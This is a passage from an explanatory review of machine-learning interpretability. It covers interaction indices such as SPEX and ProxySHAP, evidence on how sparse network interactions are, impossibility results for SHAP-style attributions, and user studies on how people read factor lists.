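| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

In a document of 1,000 words, only a few pages long, a program that checked one group of words per millisecond would need about eight minutes to check every pair and nearly two days to check every triple. It could never finish checking groups of every size. Refaeli and colleagues proved that finding a smallest sufficient set is also much harder when factors interact.

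### Interaction indices

An interaction index scores groups of factors as well as single ones. The Shapley interaction index for a pair measures how much one factor's effect changes when the other becomes known, averaged over the sets of other factors that could already be known. In the lending example, knowing the applicant's debt increases the effect of income by 0.20 if credit history is unknown and by 0.25 if it is known, so the pair's score is the average, 0.225.

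Pair scores would distinguish the three lenders above, with values of 0, 0.40 and −0.40. They don't help explain parity, where all 45 pairs have the same score, 0.056. To capture the interactions in a model, an index has to score groups of factors as large as those interactions.

Butler and colleagues score pairs of factors by applying integrated gradients twice. For the function 3x₁x₂, with both factors moving from 0 to 1, applying the method once gives each factor 1.5, the same scores as for the sum 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. For the product, the second application splits each 1.5 into 0.75 for the factor itself and 0.75 shared with the other factor, whereas for the sum the shared part is zero. In a model of house prices in Taipei, Butler and colleagues found that distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly.

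Faith-Shap (2023) covers larger groups. A developer chooses a maximum group size d, and the method approximates the model's outputs as closely as possible with a sum that has one term for every group of up to d factors. With d = 1, it returns ordinary Shapley values. For n factors, the number of terms grows roughly as n^d. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit for indices of this kind at about 20 factors. Pairs alone remain manageable for somewhat longer inputs, but in their tests the methods that covered triples couldn't handle a text of 128 sentences.

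Interaction scores are also easy to define badly. In *Beyond feature attribution*, Oh (2026) criticizes SHAP and LIME for absorbing interactions into individual factors' scores, and proposes scoring interactions separately. Oh defines a factor's "main effect" as the change in the prediction from shuffling that factor's values. A pair's interaction is the change from shuffling both factors, minus their two main effects.

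In the lending example, this gives main effects of 0.35 for income and 0.45 for debt, and an interaction of 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25. By Oh's rule, a negative number means that the factors restrain each other, but here they reinforce each other. This happens because shuffling either factor also destroys the joint effect, so both main effects include it and the subtraction removes it twice.

### SPEX

The best reply to these difficulties is that most possible interactions may not matter. If a network's output depends on only a few dozen small groups of inputs, a program could look for those groups without checking every possible group. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), relies on the number of important groups being small.

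Like LIME, SPEX starts by running the model on versions of the input with some words masked. For a classifier, it records the score for the predicted class. For a model that writes text, it records how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked input.

It then describes the outputs with a Fourier transform, which breaks a function into simple repeating patterns. Here each pattern is a small parity function. If S is the set of words left visible, the output is

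f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T), for every group T

The coefficient F(T) gives an output a plus sign when an even number of the group's words are visible and a minus sign when the number is odd. With the invented numbers for "never fails", the pair's coefficient has a size of 1, compared with 0.5 for each single word, so the interaction stands out. Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients to Harsanyi dividends because small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients. A dividend for ten factors adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so their errors can accumulate.

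Calculating every coefficient would require all 2ⁿ masks. SPEX instead uses three families of 256 masks, chosen so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins in each family. Each bin contains the sum of a huge number of coefficients, but if nearly all of them are close to zero, many bins will contain only one large coefficient.

Finally, SPEX identifies which group that coefficient belongs to. It repeats each family of masks with a particular set of words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. This changes the sign of a group's coefficient if the set includes an odd number of the group's words. For example, switching "never" alone would reverse the sign for the pair "never" and "fails", but switching both would not.

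For an input of 1,000 words, the pattern of signs identifies the group after about 50 such repeats. SPEX chooses the sets of words using an error-correcting code, like those that let a radio receiver recover a message partly corrupted by noise. Here, the noise is the many small coefficients in the bin. SPEX then subtracts the group's contribution from the other bins. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, and SPEX continues until it finds no more groups.

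For a text of 1,000 words, SPEX takes roughly 38,000 runs of the model, whereas checking every group of three words would mean going through 166 million groups. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, SPEX can only find groups of up to about five inputs, so it would miss an effect that depends on the parity of ten inputs.

They tested SPEX on three tasks:

- judging whether film reviews were positive, with DistilBERT, a small language model
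- answering questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters
- answering questions that required counting or arithmetic on a passage, also with Llama 3.2

The faithfulness test compared SPEX's formula with the model's actual outputs on 10,000 new random masks. SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score inputs one at a time, and it worked on inputs of about 1,000 words. On inputs short enough for other interaction indices to run, SPEX was about as faithful as they were.

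The random masks in this test hide about half the words, so a formula that predicts the model's response to such fragments may not predict its response to a small change in the original text. Other results are closer to what a reader would want to know. In one question with 128 sentences of background, people had marked three sentences as necessary for the answer, and those three formed SPEX's strongest three-way interaction.

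Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the strongest negative scores to the two uses of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This interaction suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original puzzle, which is a more useful diagnosis than attributing the error to one word.

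Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse. It may also need too many runs for a slow or expensive model, and people are slow to make sense of the interactions it finds.

### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (*ProxySPEX*, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. They found that important interactions tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three inputs matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too. In 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning, they removed one input at a time from the strongest interactions. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest.

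Gradient-boosted trees learn this kind of structure well because each tree adds one factor at a time to those it has already used. ProxySPEX masks the input at random, trains trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from them. On tasks with up to 512 inputs, it was about 15–25% more faithful than a method that scored inputs one at a time. Removing the inputs it identified as most influential also changed the output over 20% more.

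The trees perform worse when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. Parity is the extreme example, since it has one large interaction and no effects from smaller sets of factors for a tree to build on. Even when ProxySPEX works well, the explanation is long. It took about 200 coefficients to match the faithfulness of the full set, far more than the four reasons on a credit notice.

Another problem is that ProxySPEX describes the trees, which may differ from the model they imitate. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which corrects for the difference in the same way as Tree MSR. ProxySHAP also calculates interaction scores from trees faster, so it can keep more terms. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method, and it could handle more than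 1,000 inputs.

However, the correction works best when there are few inputs. With n inputs and groups of up to k, its error depends on the size of n^(k−1) relative to the number of runs. For 1,000 inputs and groups of three, a developer would need far more than a million runs to keep the error small. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, so for long texts ProxySHAP still mostly describes its trees. They could check every combination only when there were at most 25 inputs. As with Tree MSR, their larger tests on tables of data used tree-based models, although ProxySHAP also did well on other types of model.

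### How sparse the interactions are

All these methods depend on the claim that trained networks use few interactions. Ren and colleagues found that 10 to 100 terms were enough to approximate the outputs of most networks they studied. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) extended this finding to newer models, including image classifiers and language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

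Zhang and colleagues used AND terms, which apply only when every input in a group is visible, and OR terms, which apply when at least one is. With ten inputs, there are about 2,000 possible terms, of which an average of 10 to 79 had a substantial effect, depending on the model. The 100 strongest terms reproduced the outputs for all the masked versions with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models didn't need noticeably more terms than smaller ones.

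This is good evidence that the networks are far from parity-like, but it covers only nine or ten inputs at a time. The researchers selected ten words or phrases from each prompt, or ten patches from each image, and studied the interactions among them. A real prompt may have thousands of words, and the experiment doesn't show how the number of terms grows with length. A sparse explanation can also still be long. An explanation with 79 terms for ten inputs is small compared with 2,000, but it is nearly eight times as long as a list of the inputs.

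The way researchers extract the terms also makes them sparser. There are twice as many possible AND and OR terms as there are outputs to match, so many sets of terms fit equally well. According to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the standard procedure chooses the set with the smallest total effect, which favors sets with a few large terms. This set is a valid short description of the outputs, but another valid description of the same network could be much longer.

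The joint terms also depend on the baseline. Ren and colleagues adjusted their baseline values specifically so that fewer of the terms would be non-zero. Parity has one joint term when the baseline is an average over all combinations. If the baseline is instead a single case with ten "no" answers, and the real case has ten "yes" answers, all 1,023 groups have non-zero terms, and the largest term has a magnitude of 512.

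*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) set out to prove mathematically that well-trained networks usually have few important interactions. The proof has three conditions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the first as requiring that the network have no interactions of extremely high order, so the proof assumes part of what a skeptic would question.

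The newer argument by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the average output changes smoothly and never falls as more inputs become visible. Parity fails the smoothness condition because its average stays at 0.50 until the last input becomes visible, then jumps to 1. Most of the real inputs they tested met both conditions. But their limit on the number of terms also depends on how much positive and negative terms cancel out, which they measured and didn't derive.

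Large groups do appear in practice. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the interactions of different language models given the same prompt, and report that a prompt typically yields 50 to 150. Interactions shared by two models mostly involved few words. Those found in only one model tended to involve more words, and their positive and negative effects largely canceled out, so Lou and colleagues regard them as closer to noise. That is reasonable for the original prompt, but the effects may no longer cancel after someone changes a word, because only the interactions that include that word would change.

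In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly pairs of inputs interact when different numbers of other inputs are visible. Across networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes, interactions were strong when very few or nearly all of the other inputs were visible, and weak in between. They attribute the weak interactions to a less consistent training signal, because a medium-sized set of visible inputs can be chosen in far more ways.

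Deng and colleagues use "order" to mean the number of other visible inputs, not the size of the interacting group, so their result doesn't directly contradict the finding that most interactions involve small groups. The result is still hard to reconcile with a model that has only pairwise interactions, because each pair would then interact equally strongly in every context. If a pair's interaction strength varies with the context, larger groups must also be involved.

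Most of this evidence, including the challenge, comes from overlapping teams that include Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The success of SPEX and ProxySPEX gives some separate support, because a different team developed them using a different kind of term and tested them on inputs with hundreds of words. Both methods improved on single-input scores, so the interactions were large enough to matter in those tasks. However, Kang and colleagues chose their three tasks because the tasks required models to combine inputs, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

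## What readers can and cannot learn from a list

People who receive a list of factors usually use it to draw conclusions about other cases. A refused applicant who reads "high debt" expects that paying off some of it would lower her risk score. A doctor who reads that blood pressure raised a patient's predicted risk expects the predicted risk to fall if the pressure does. The scores assigned to the factors may not support these conclusions, even if those scores are exact and the reader reasons perfectly, and human readers also have limited time and attention.

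### An ideal reader

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered a perfect reader who knows what type of model made a prediction and sees the exact scores for that one case. The reader must choose between two accounts of what happens when one factor changes slightly, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The paper proves that for many types of model, including most neural networks, the reader can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss.

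The theorem covers scores that have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change from the baseline. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each factor, each factor's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

An example with one factor shows how the proof works. Suppose two lenders' models predict risk from debt alone, and an applicant owes $20,000. The two people in the reference group owe $10,000 and $30,000. Each model's output follows a straight line between the debts in the table.

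| Debt | Risk under Model A | Risk under Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $18,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **$20,000 (the applicant)** | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| $22,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| $30,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The baseline is 0.30 for both models, so debt scores 0.20 in both. Paying off $2,000 would lower the applicant's risk to 0.40 under Model A but raise it to 0.60 under Model B.

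The reader sees the same score in both cases, so she has to answer in the same way. If she says that risk rises with debt with probability p, she is right about Model A with probability p and right about Model B with probability 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues write the general result as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity here is the reader's lowest chance of being right across all models for which the first account is true, and sensitivity is the same measure for the second account. Guessing by coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

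The general proof starts with any behavior near the applicant, then adjusts the model's outputs further away until the average over the reference group produces the desired score. For several factors, it builds one such function per factor and adds them together. Two models that behave identically near the applicant can therefore have completely different scores, and a score of zero doesn't mean that a factor has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry criteria didn't affect patients' survival, an inference that isn't valid in general.

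The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the factor can vary around its present value and the reference group includes some values outside the range in question. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Many neural networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. These networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, so even moderately large ones are flexible enough. Linear models are not, because their slope is the same everywhere and a reader who knows the baseline can work out the slope from the score.

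This is a worst-case result, because the reader has to be right about every model of the given type, including models that no lender would train. If 99% of real credit models resembled Model A, a reader who always assumed that risk rises with debt would nearly always be right, but her specificity or sensitivity would still be zero because of the other 1%.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for models too simple for their main theorem to cover. These models have the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for between 25% and 50% of the models. For example, suppose a = 1 and n = 2, and the baseline values average 0 while their squares average 0.6. The output is rising at x = 1, but the score is −0.6.

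The inference fails because a model's response to a factor can change direction between the applicant and the reference group. The proof works with one factor, and the models it constructs are additive, so the failure doesn't depend on having many factors or on factors acting together. The theorem applies to a fixed model, so it is separate from the one by Caraker and colleagues, which concerns rankings that change when a developer retrains a model.

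### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't settle whether the scores are a good guide for models produced by ordinary training. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and computed scores for 20 cases per network. Five datasets were tables about credit approval, wines, chess, proteins and the age of abalone. The other three were small images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects.

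They used the scores to answer two questions about a factor:

- Does raising it increase the output more than lowering it?
- Does the output respond to it more strongly than to 80% of other factors?

To get the right answers, the researchers ran each network on 20 copies of the case, varying the factor by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Most of the tables had only about ten factors, so long lists don't explain the failures. The plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, use only the model's behavior near the case. They did much better on some tables but also failed on others. Bilodeau and colleagues say that without strong knowledge of the data and model, nobody could know in advance which method would work.

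Every method performed close to chance on images. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so this fits the claim that scores become less useful as the number of factors grows. But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the image networks also had a different design, and a single pixel probably affects an output much less than a column in a table does. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tables had learned fairly simple functions, which would make the gradient a better guide.

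Both questions concern small changes, which favors methods that examine them. Readers who want to compare a case with a reference group can still rely on SHAP, which makes that comparison. But the results count against treating a SHAP score as advice about what to change.

A more recent test was slightly more favorable to SHAP. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for features inside a network with the effects of changing those features directly. Most of the associations between scores and effects disappeared after statistical correction. Scores for individual cases did retain some information about the direction of an effect, but averaging them over many cases removed it. Agreement between scoring methods also didn't indicate whether they agreed with the measured effects, so a developer who gets the same list from two methods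 can't take this as confirmation.

### What the reader already knows about the model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (November 2026 version) extends the problem to other types of explanation. It starts with all the models the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction rules out every tree that gives a different output for this case, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, for some possible sample of other cases, it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that the reader couldn't already exclude.

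This is a low standard, but several common explanations fail it when the reader can't exclude very complicated models.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose gradient is limited in size and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP scores | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
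| Some case with a different decision | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |

The argument for SHAP assumes that factors vary continuously. An applicant's SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can isolate any other applicant in a tiny region and give them any prediction without changing her scores.

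The result holds even for additive models, if each term can be a tree of any depth. Each score is then exact, but it gives the factor's contribution at only one value. The applicant learns how much her $20,000 debt contributed, but she can't be sure what a debt of $18,000 would contribute. More explanations don't remove the uncertainty about untested values, because a deep enough tree can match any finite number of explanations and still give any output elsewhere.

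A counterfactual is more useful if it is provably the nearest case with a different decision, because every case closer to the applicant's than that one must then get the same decision as hers. This is informative for decision trees of any depth. The programs that lenders and researchers normally use to search for counterfactuals don't guarantee that the one they find is the nearest.

The paper's standard for an informative explanation requires certainty, so a reader who thinks wildly irregular models are unlikely may still learn something from a list. The paper says that explanations that fail this standard can still be useful rules of thumb for finding errors in code or exploring data, and that the main danger is in legal and safety-critical decisions, where people expect to rely on them.

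Its proposed remedy is to add a fact about the model to the explanation, such as a limit on the model's depth or on how quickly its output can change. This makes the explanation informative, but possibly only slightly. A tree with a depth limit of ten can still have 1,024 different outputs, and the theorem doesn't measure how much the scores reveal about them.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the reader wants to know and then running the model to find out. In the debt example, one run with a debt of $18,000 is enough to tell Model A from Model B. In the same way, a lender could answer any specific question of this kind, such as whether a smaller loan would have been approved.

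Broader questions take more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a factor has any effect within a certain range. She can try random values in the range and check whether the output ever changes noticeably. Let δ be the width of the range, ε the smallest effect she cares about, and L the fastest rate at which the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues give her chance of detecting an effect with n runs as

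1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the factor has no effect, she never raises a false alarm. To test m factors together, she has to vary them all at once, and the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) becomes (2ε/(Lδ))ᵐ. The table uses an example from the paper, with a 5% change in the factors, a 1% effect on the output and L = 1.

| Factors tested together | Runs for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 224 |
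| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 209 million |

These figures assume that the effect peaks away from the edges of the range, and the auditor needs more runs if it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in the worst case, although the auditor may need far fewer runs if the model has a simpler structure.

Testing 100 factors one at a time would take only about 500 runs, but it would miss effects that appear only when several factors change together. For example, Lender C's model applies its full penalty if an applicant has either low income or high debt. If an applicant has both, an auditor who improved each one separately would see no change and might conclude that neither mattered.

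The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change. The impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients holds even for models with such a limit.

Querying the model is a practical remedy for developers and auditors, who can run it as often as they like. Applicants have to rely on the lender to answer their questions or provide a tool for trying out changes. A lender who wants to keep the model secret may refuse, since enough answers would let an outsider copy it.

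### Two factors or eight

Readers may fail to use even a complete and correct explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. One version of the model used two factors, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other added six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weight of each factor, while others saw only the apartment's details and the predicted price.

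Every participant could see all eight facts about each apartment, and both versions of the model gave the same rounded price for each of the ten ordinary apartments in the main test. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw two factors with their weights were the best at predicting the model's output. A linear model with eight terms is simple by the standards of machine learning, but people who saw eight factors with their weights were the worst at predicting its output, behind even those who saw no weights, and also made the least accurate price estimates of the four groups with a model. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons for the eight-factor group, but the second experiment produced the same pattern.

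In an experiment on pricing apartments, showing participants a simple model with its weights didn't make them follow it more closely. Participants with a model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than those without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its prices.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The table compares how well people corrected that price with and without seeing the weights.

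| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

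Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Their fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning removed the difference. That experiment used only the two-factor model, since the number of factors hadn't seemed to strongly affect whether people noticed mistakes. Showing the weights did more to make people trust bad predictions than the length of the list did.

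People can learn a short rule well enough to apply it to new cases. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who had seen the two-factor weights made initial guesses closer to the model's prediction, before seeing that prediction. But a typical factor list gives readers less information than those weights. It might include "number of bathrooms" but not the $350,000 that each one adds, which readers need to calculate the effect of another bathroom.

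### Longer explanations

Adding lines to an explanation reliably slows people down, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues showed 600 people rules for feeding or treating imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules, which ran from two to ten lines. A largely overlapping team ran a similar study with 900 people in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They also asked participants to work out the recommendation themselves and to say whether changing one input would alter the result.

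| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for each line | 3.3–3.8 seconds | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| Extra time for each new concept | 4.6–8.4 seconds | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| Effect of more lines on accuracy | Slight fall | No clear effect |

The design of the studies may explain the small effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who did badly on practice questions. Only 367 of the 900 people in the later study remained in the analysis. Refused applicants aren't screened this way, and some may give up on a long notice instead of spending more time on it.

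Questions about the effect of changing an input, such as whether a smaller loan would have been approved, were the hardest. In the part of the later study that varied length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer these questions than to work out the recommendation, and they got more of them wrong.

In both studies, people also took about 8 to 15 seconds longer when the rules defined a new concept on a separate line than when the rules included its full meaning wherever it applied. Grouping related factors under one label may have the same drawback, since readers have to learn what the label covers. A familiar label such as "payment history" may slow them down less than a concept invented for an experiment.

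The participants in these tests mostly had to find the rules that applied to the case, so extra lines gave them more to search through. In a list of reasons such as a credit notice, every line applies to the applicant, and the difficulty is instead in judging how the reasons combine.

Longer explanations can also affect how much people trust a system. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of software that advises doctors. Very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much. Short explanations or none prevented this overreliance but reduced trust. Lage and colleagues also cite a small 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which more complete explanations helped people understand how a recommendation system worked. A longer list can therefore improve understanding and still make people less likely to question a bad decision.

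### More factors shown and more factors that matter

The experiments on prices and aliens changed how much information people saw but kept the number of factors that mattered roughly constant. The six extra factors in the apartment model barely changed its predictions, so people who ignored them lost little. In the study by Lage and colleagues, every answer depended on exactly three inputs, whether the explanation had two lines or ten.

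The results therefore give reasons to keep a list short, but they don't measure what readers lose when a short list describes a decision that depends on many factors. For example, applicant A, with four weaknesses, and applicant B, with forty, could receive similar notices listing four reasons, but fixing those four would win approval only for A.

An experiment could measure how many people would expect approval both when the model relies on four factors and when it relies on forty. Researchers could show everyone a list of four reasons, vary the number of factors the model used, and ask participants to predict what would happen if the applicant fixed all four. They could then state on some of the lists that the four reasons account for only 10% of the shortfall, and see whether the predictions improve.

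## Why deep neural networks are the hardest case

A short list can fail without any neural network. Applicant B's forty small weaknesses would defeat one in a simple points system, and two factors are enough for an interaction. The argument about deep learning is that both problems are likely to occur there together, and for the same reason that people want lists in the first place. It has four steps:

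1. Developers choose deep networks for problems where accuracy depends on combining many weak signals.
2. The inputs are pixels or pieces of text, which aren't reasons that a person would give.
3. Each layer of the network can create joint effects.
4. People most want an explanation when they can't see the pattern themselves, which is often true of the same problems.

If all four hold, the difficulty of the problem causes both the demand for a list and the list's failure.

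### Many weak signals

*Explainability* points out that developers often use machine learning because they don't know how to solve a problem with fixed, simple rules. If one or two factors determined the answer, somebody would probably have found the rule already.

Suppose each signal is a yes-or-no clue that is right 55% of the time, the clues make their mistakes independently, and the model goes with the majority.

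| Signals | Accuracy | Share of signals that a list of four can name |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 80% |
| 21 | 68% | 19% |
| 101 | 84% | 4% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.4% |

Increasing the number of signals from five to 1,001 makes a poor model excellent, but it also makes a list of four signals, which was nearly complete, almost worthless. Real signals overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly than in the table. Some are also much stronger than others, so a short list works better.

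This model, though, is a tally with no layers, and anyone with enough patience could check it by hand. The first step therefore doesn't depend on neural networks. If a problem requires many factors to predict accurately, any accurate model of it will be hard to summarize.

Selbst and Barocas describe how Lasso regression can make a model more accurate with fewer factors, because the weak patterns it drops are often accidents in the training data. Many developers believe they have to trade readability for accuracy, but Selbst and Barocas cite critics who object that this belief is based on neither a rigorous definition of readability nor empirical studies.

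### Pixels and pieces of words

The inputs to a credit model can serve as reasons because experts chose ones that mean something to a lender, such as "length of employment". An image network, by contrast, receives a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, none of which means anything alone. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly all the numbers but not the object in the picture. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token such as "not" isn't a reason until the reader knows what it applies to.

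The factors listed for a deep neural network's decision can be hard to interpret even when the list is short. A doctor would learn very little about a scan from even a perfectly faithful list of the 20 most influential pixels. In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients did no better than chance on images. Patches of an image are easier to interpret than pixels, but if a patch shows an animal's ear, the reader still can't tell whether the ear's shape, color or position mattered.

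### How layers create joint effects

Suppose one of a network's units, which outputs zero whenever its total is negative, has two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, coded as 1 and 0, and computes

max(0, a + b − 1)

A single unit can create an interaction by outputting 1 only when both of its inputs are "yes". A unit in the next layer can combine two such outputs in the same way, so that it outputs 1 only when all four original inputs are "yes". Each further layer can double the number of inputs, so after ten layers one output can depend jointly on 1,024 of them.

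Decision trees can combine fewer factors into a joint effect than deep neural networks can. A branch that tests six factors can create a joint effect among only those six, and adding up the outputs of hundreds of trees doesn't raise that limit.

The number of layers determines what a network could do, but training may leave most of this capacity unused. The studies that found few important interactions among nine or ten inputs suggest that it often does. Nobody can rule out large joint effects in a deep network without testing for them, but the number of layers doesn't show that they are common.

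### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

People can fail to understand a model in two ways, and a list of factors helps with only one. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can understand them by inspection. They say a model is harder to follow if its output doesn't change at a steady rate, if raising an input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it, if a small change can produce a sudden jump, or if it uses many variables. Their test is whether a person could run the model in their head and predict its output for a new or altered case.

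A model is nonintuitive if people can read its rule but can't see why it should hold. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who expects marketers to learn which style of shoe to advertise to people from the fruit they eat for breakfast. That rule has only one factor, so a list can state it completely, but the list doesn't show why the rule holds. To judge whether such a rule is reasonable, Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how the developers built the model, including the choices they considered and rejected.

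Deep networks are often both inscrutable and nonintuitive, because developers use them to find patterns that people have missed. A short list of factors can make a network seem understandable and so hide how nonintuitive it is. If a network refuses a loan and the notice lists "high debt" and "short credit history", the decision looks like one any bank officer might have made, even if the network uses debt in a way no officer would recognize. Selbst and Barocas warn that readers naturally assume the reasons for one decision also apply to similar cases, which a complex model may decide on a quite different basis.

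Demand for explanations depends on the stakes as well as on how hard the pattern is to see. Hardly anyone asks why a phone labeled a photograph "cat", although nobody could write down the rule. People ask about loans, parole and diagnoses because the results matter to them. In lending, demand has been high for decades even though the models stayed simple. The argument from a shared cause is therefore strongest in areas such as medical imaging, where the stakes are high and even experts may struggle to say what the pattern is.

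### Networks that use few inputs and trees that use many

A particular decision by a network with a million inputs may still depend on only a handful of them, just as one Facebook page out of thousands was enough to explain an advertisement.

The better evidence comes from comparing different models on the same data. Anchors covered fewer cases for a neural network than for boosted trees, and in the freight study, retraining changed the network's top five factors more than it changed the tree-based models'. These results support the claim that networks are harder to summarize, but the data were ordinary tables with at most a few dozen factors.

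Large collections of trees can have the same problem as deep networks. If a lender's model has 500 trees and each branch makes six tests, a single application goes through 3,000 tests before the model adds up the results. TreeSHAP can score every factor exactly, but that doesn't shorten the list. Deep networks are still the hardest case, because trees limit how many factors can combine in a joint effect and allow exact scores to be computed quickly.

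### When a simple model would do

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of *Improving Decision Sparsity*, argued in 2019 that firms should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She holds that carefully built simple models often match complex ones on tabular data, where the factors are meaningful quantities such as age and income. She also argues that an explanation produced after the fact must be wrong somewhere, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it.

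The short scorecard for predicting rearrest, for example, was about as accurate as commercial tools on the same data, according to *Explainability*. If everyone used such a scorecard, there would be no complicated model to summarize. But rearrest is hard to predict by any method, so many extra factors may have added little accuracy.

Models that add up separate effects and a few interactions are a compromise. The ones that Refaeli and colleagues built for two medical datasets lost about three percentage points of accuracy, which means about 300 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 patients. That loss may be acceptable in a model whose reasons people can read.

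Developers sometimes need a complex model to find a pattern that a simple model could express. Selbst and Barocas explain that the usual method for learning a decision tree chooses one test at a time and never revises earlier choices, so it can miss patterns that a small tree could represent. A developer can train a more powerful model and then fit a simple one to its predictions. The simple model often performs far better than one trained directly on the data, although imitating a deep network may take more branches than anyone could read. If the imitation is highly accurate, *Explainability* suggests asking why the developer doesn't use a readable model instead.

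Deep networks have long been the most accurate models for images, speech and text, and they have also started to lead on some tables. In January 2025, Nature published a comparison in which TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat tuned tree ensembles on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. This result weakens Rudin's argument as a general rule, but a lender can still test whether the argument holds for its own data by training both kinds of model and measuring the difference.

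Her argument works best when people have already defined meaningful factors. A network that receives raw pixels has to construct its own factors, which a simple sum over pixels can't do.

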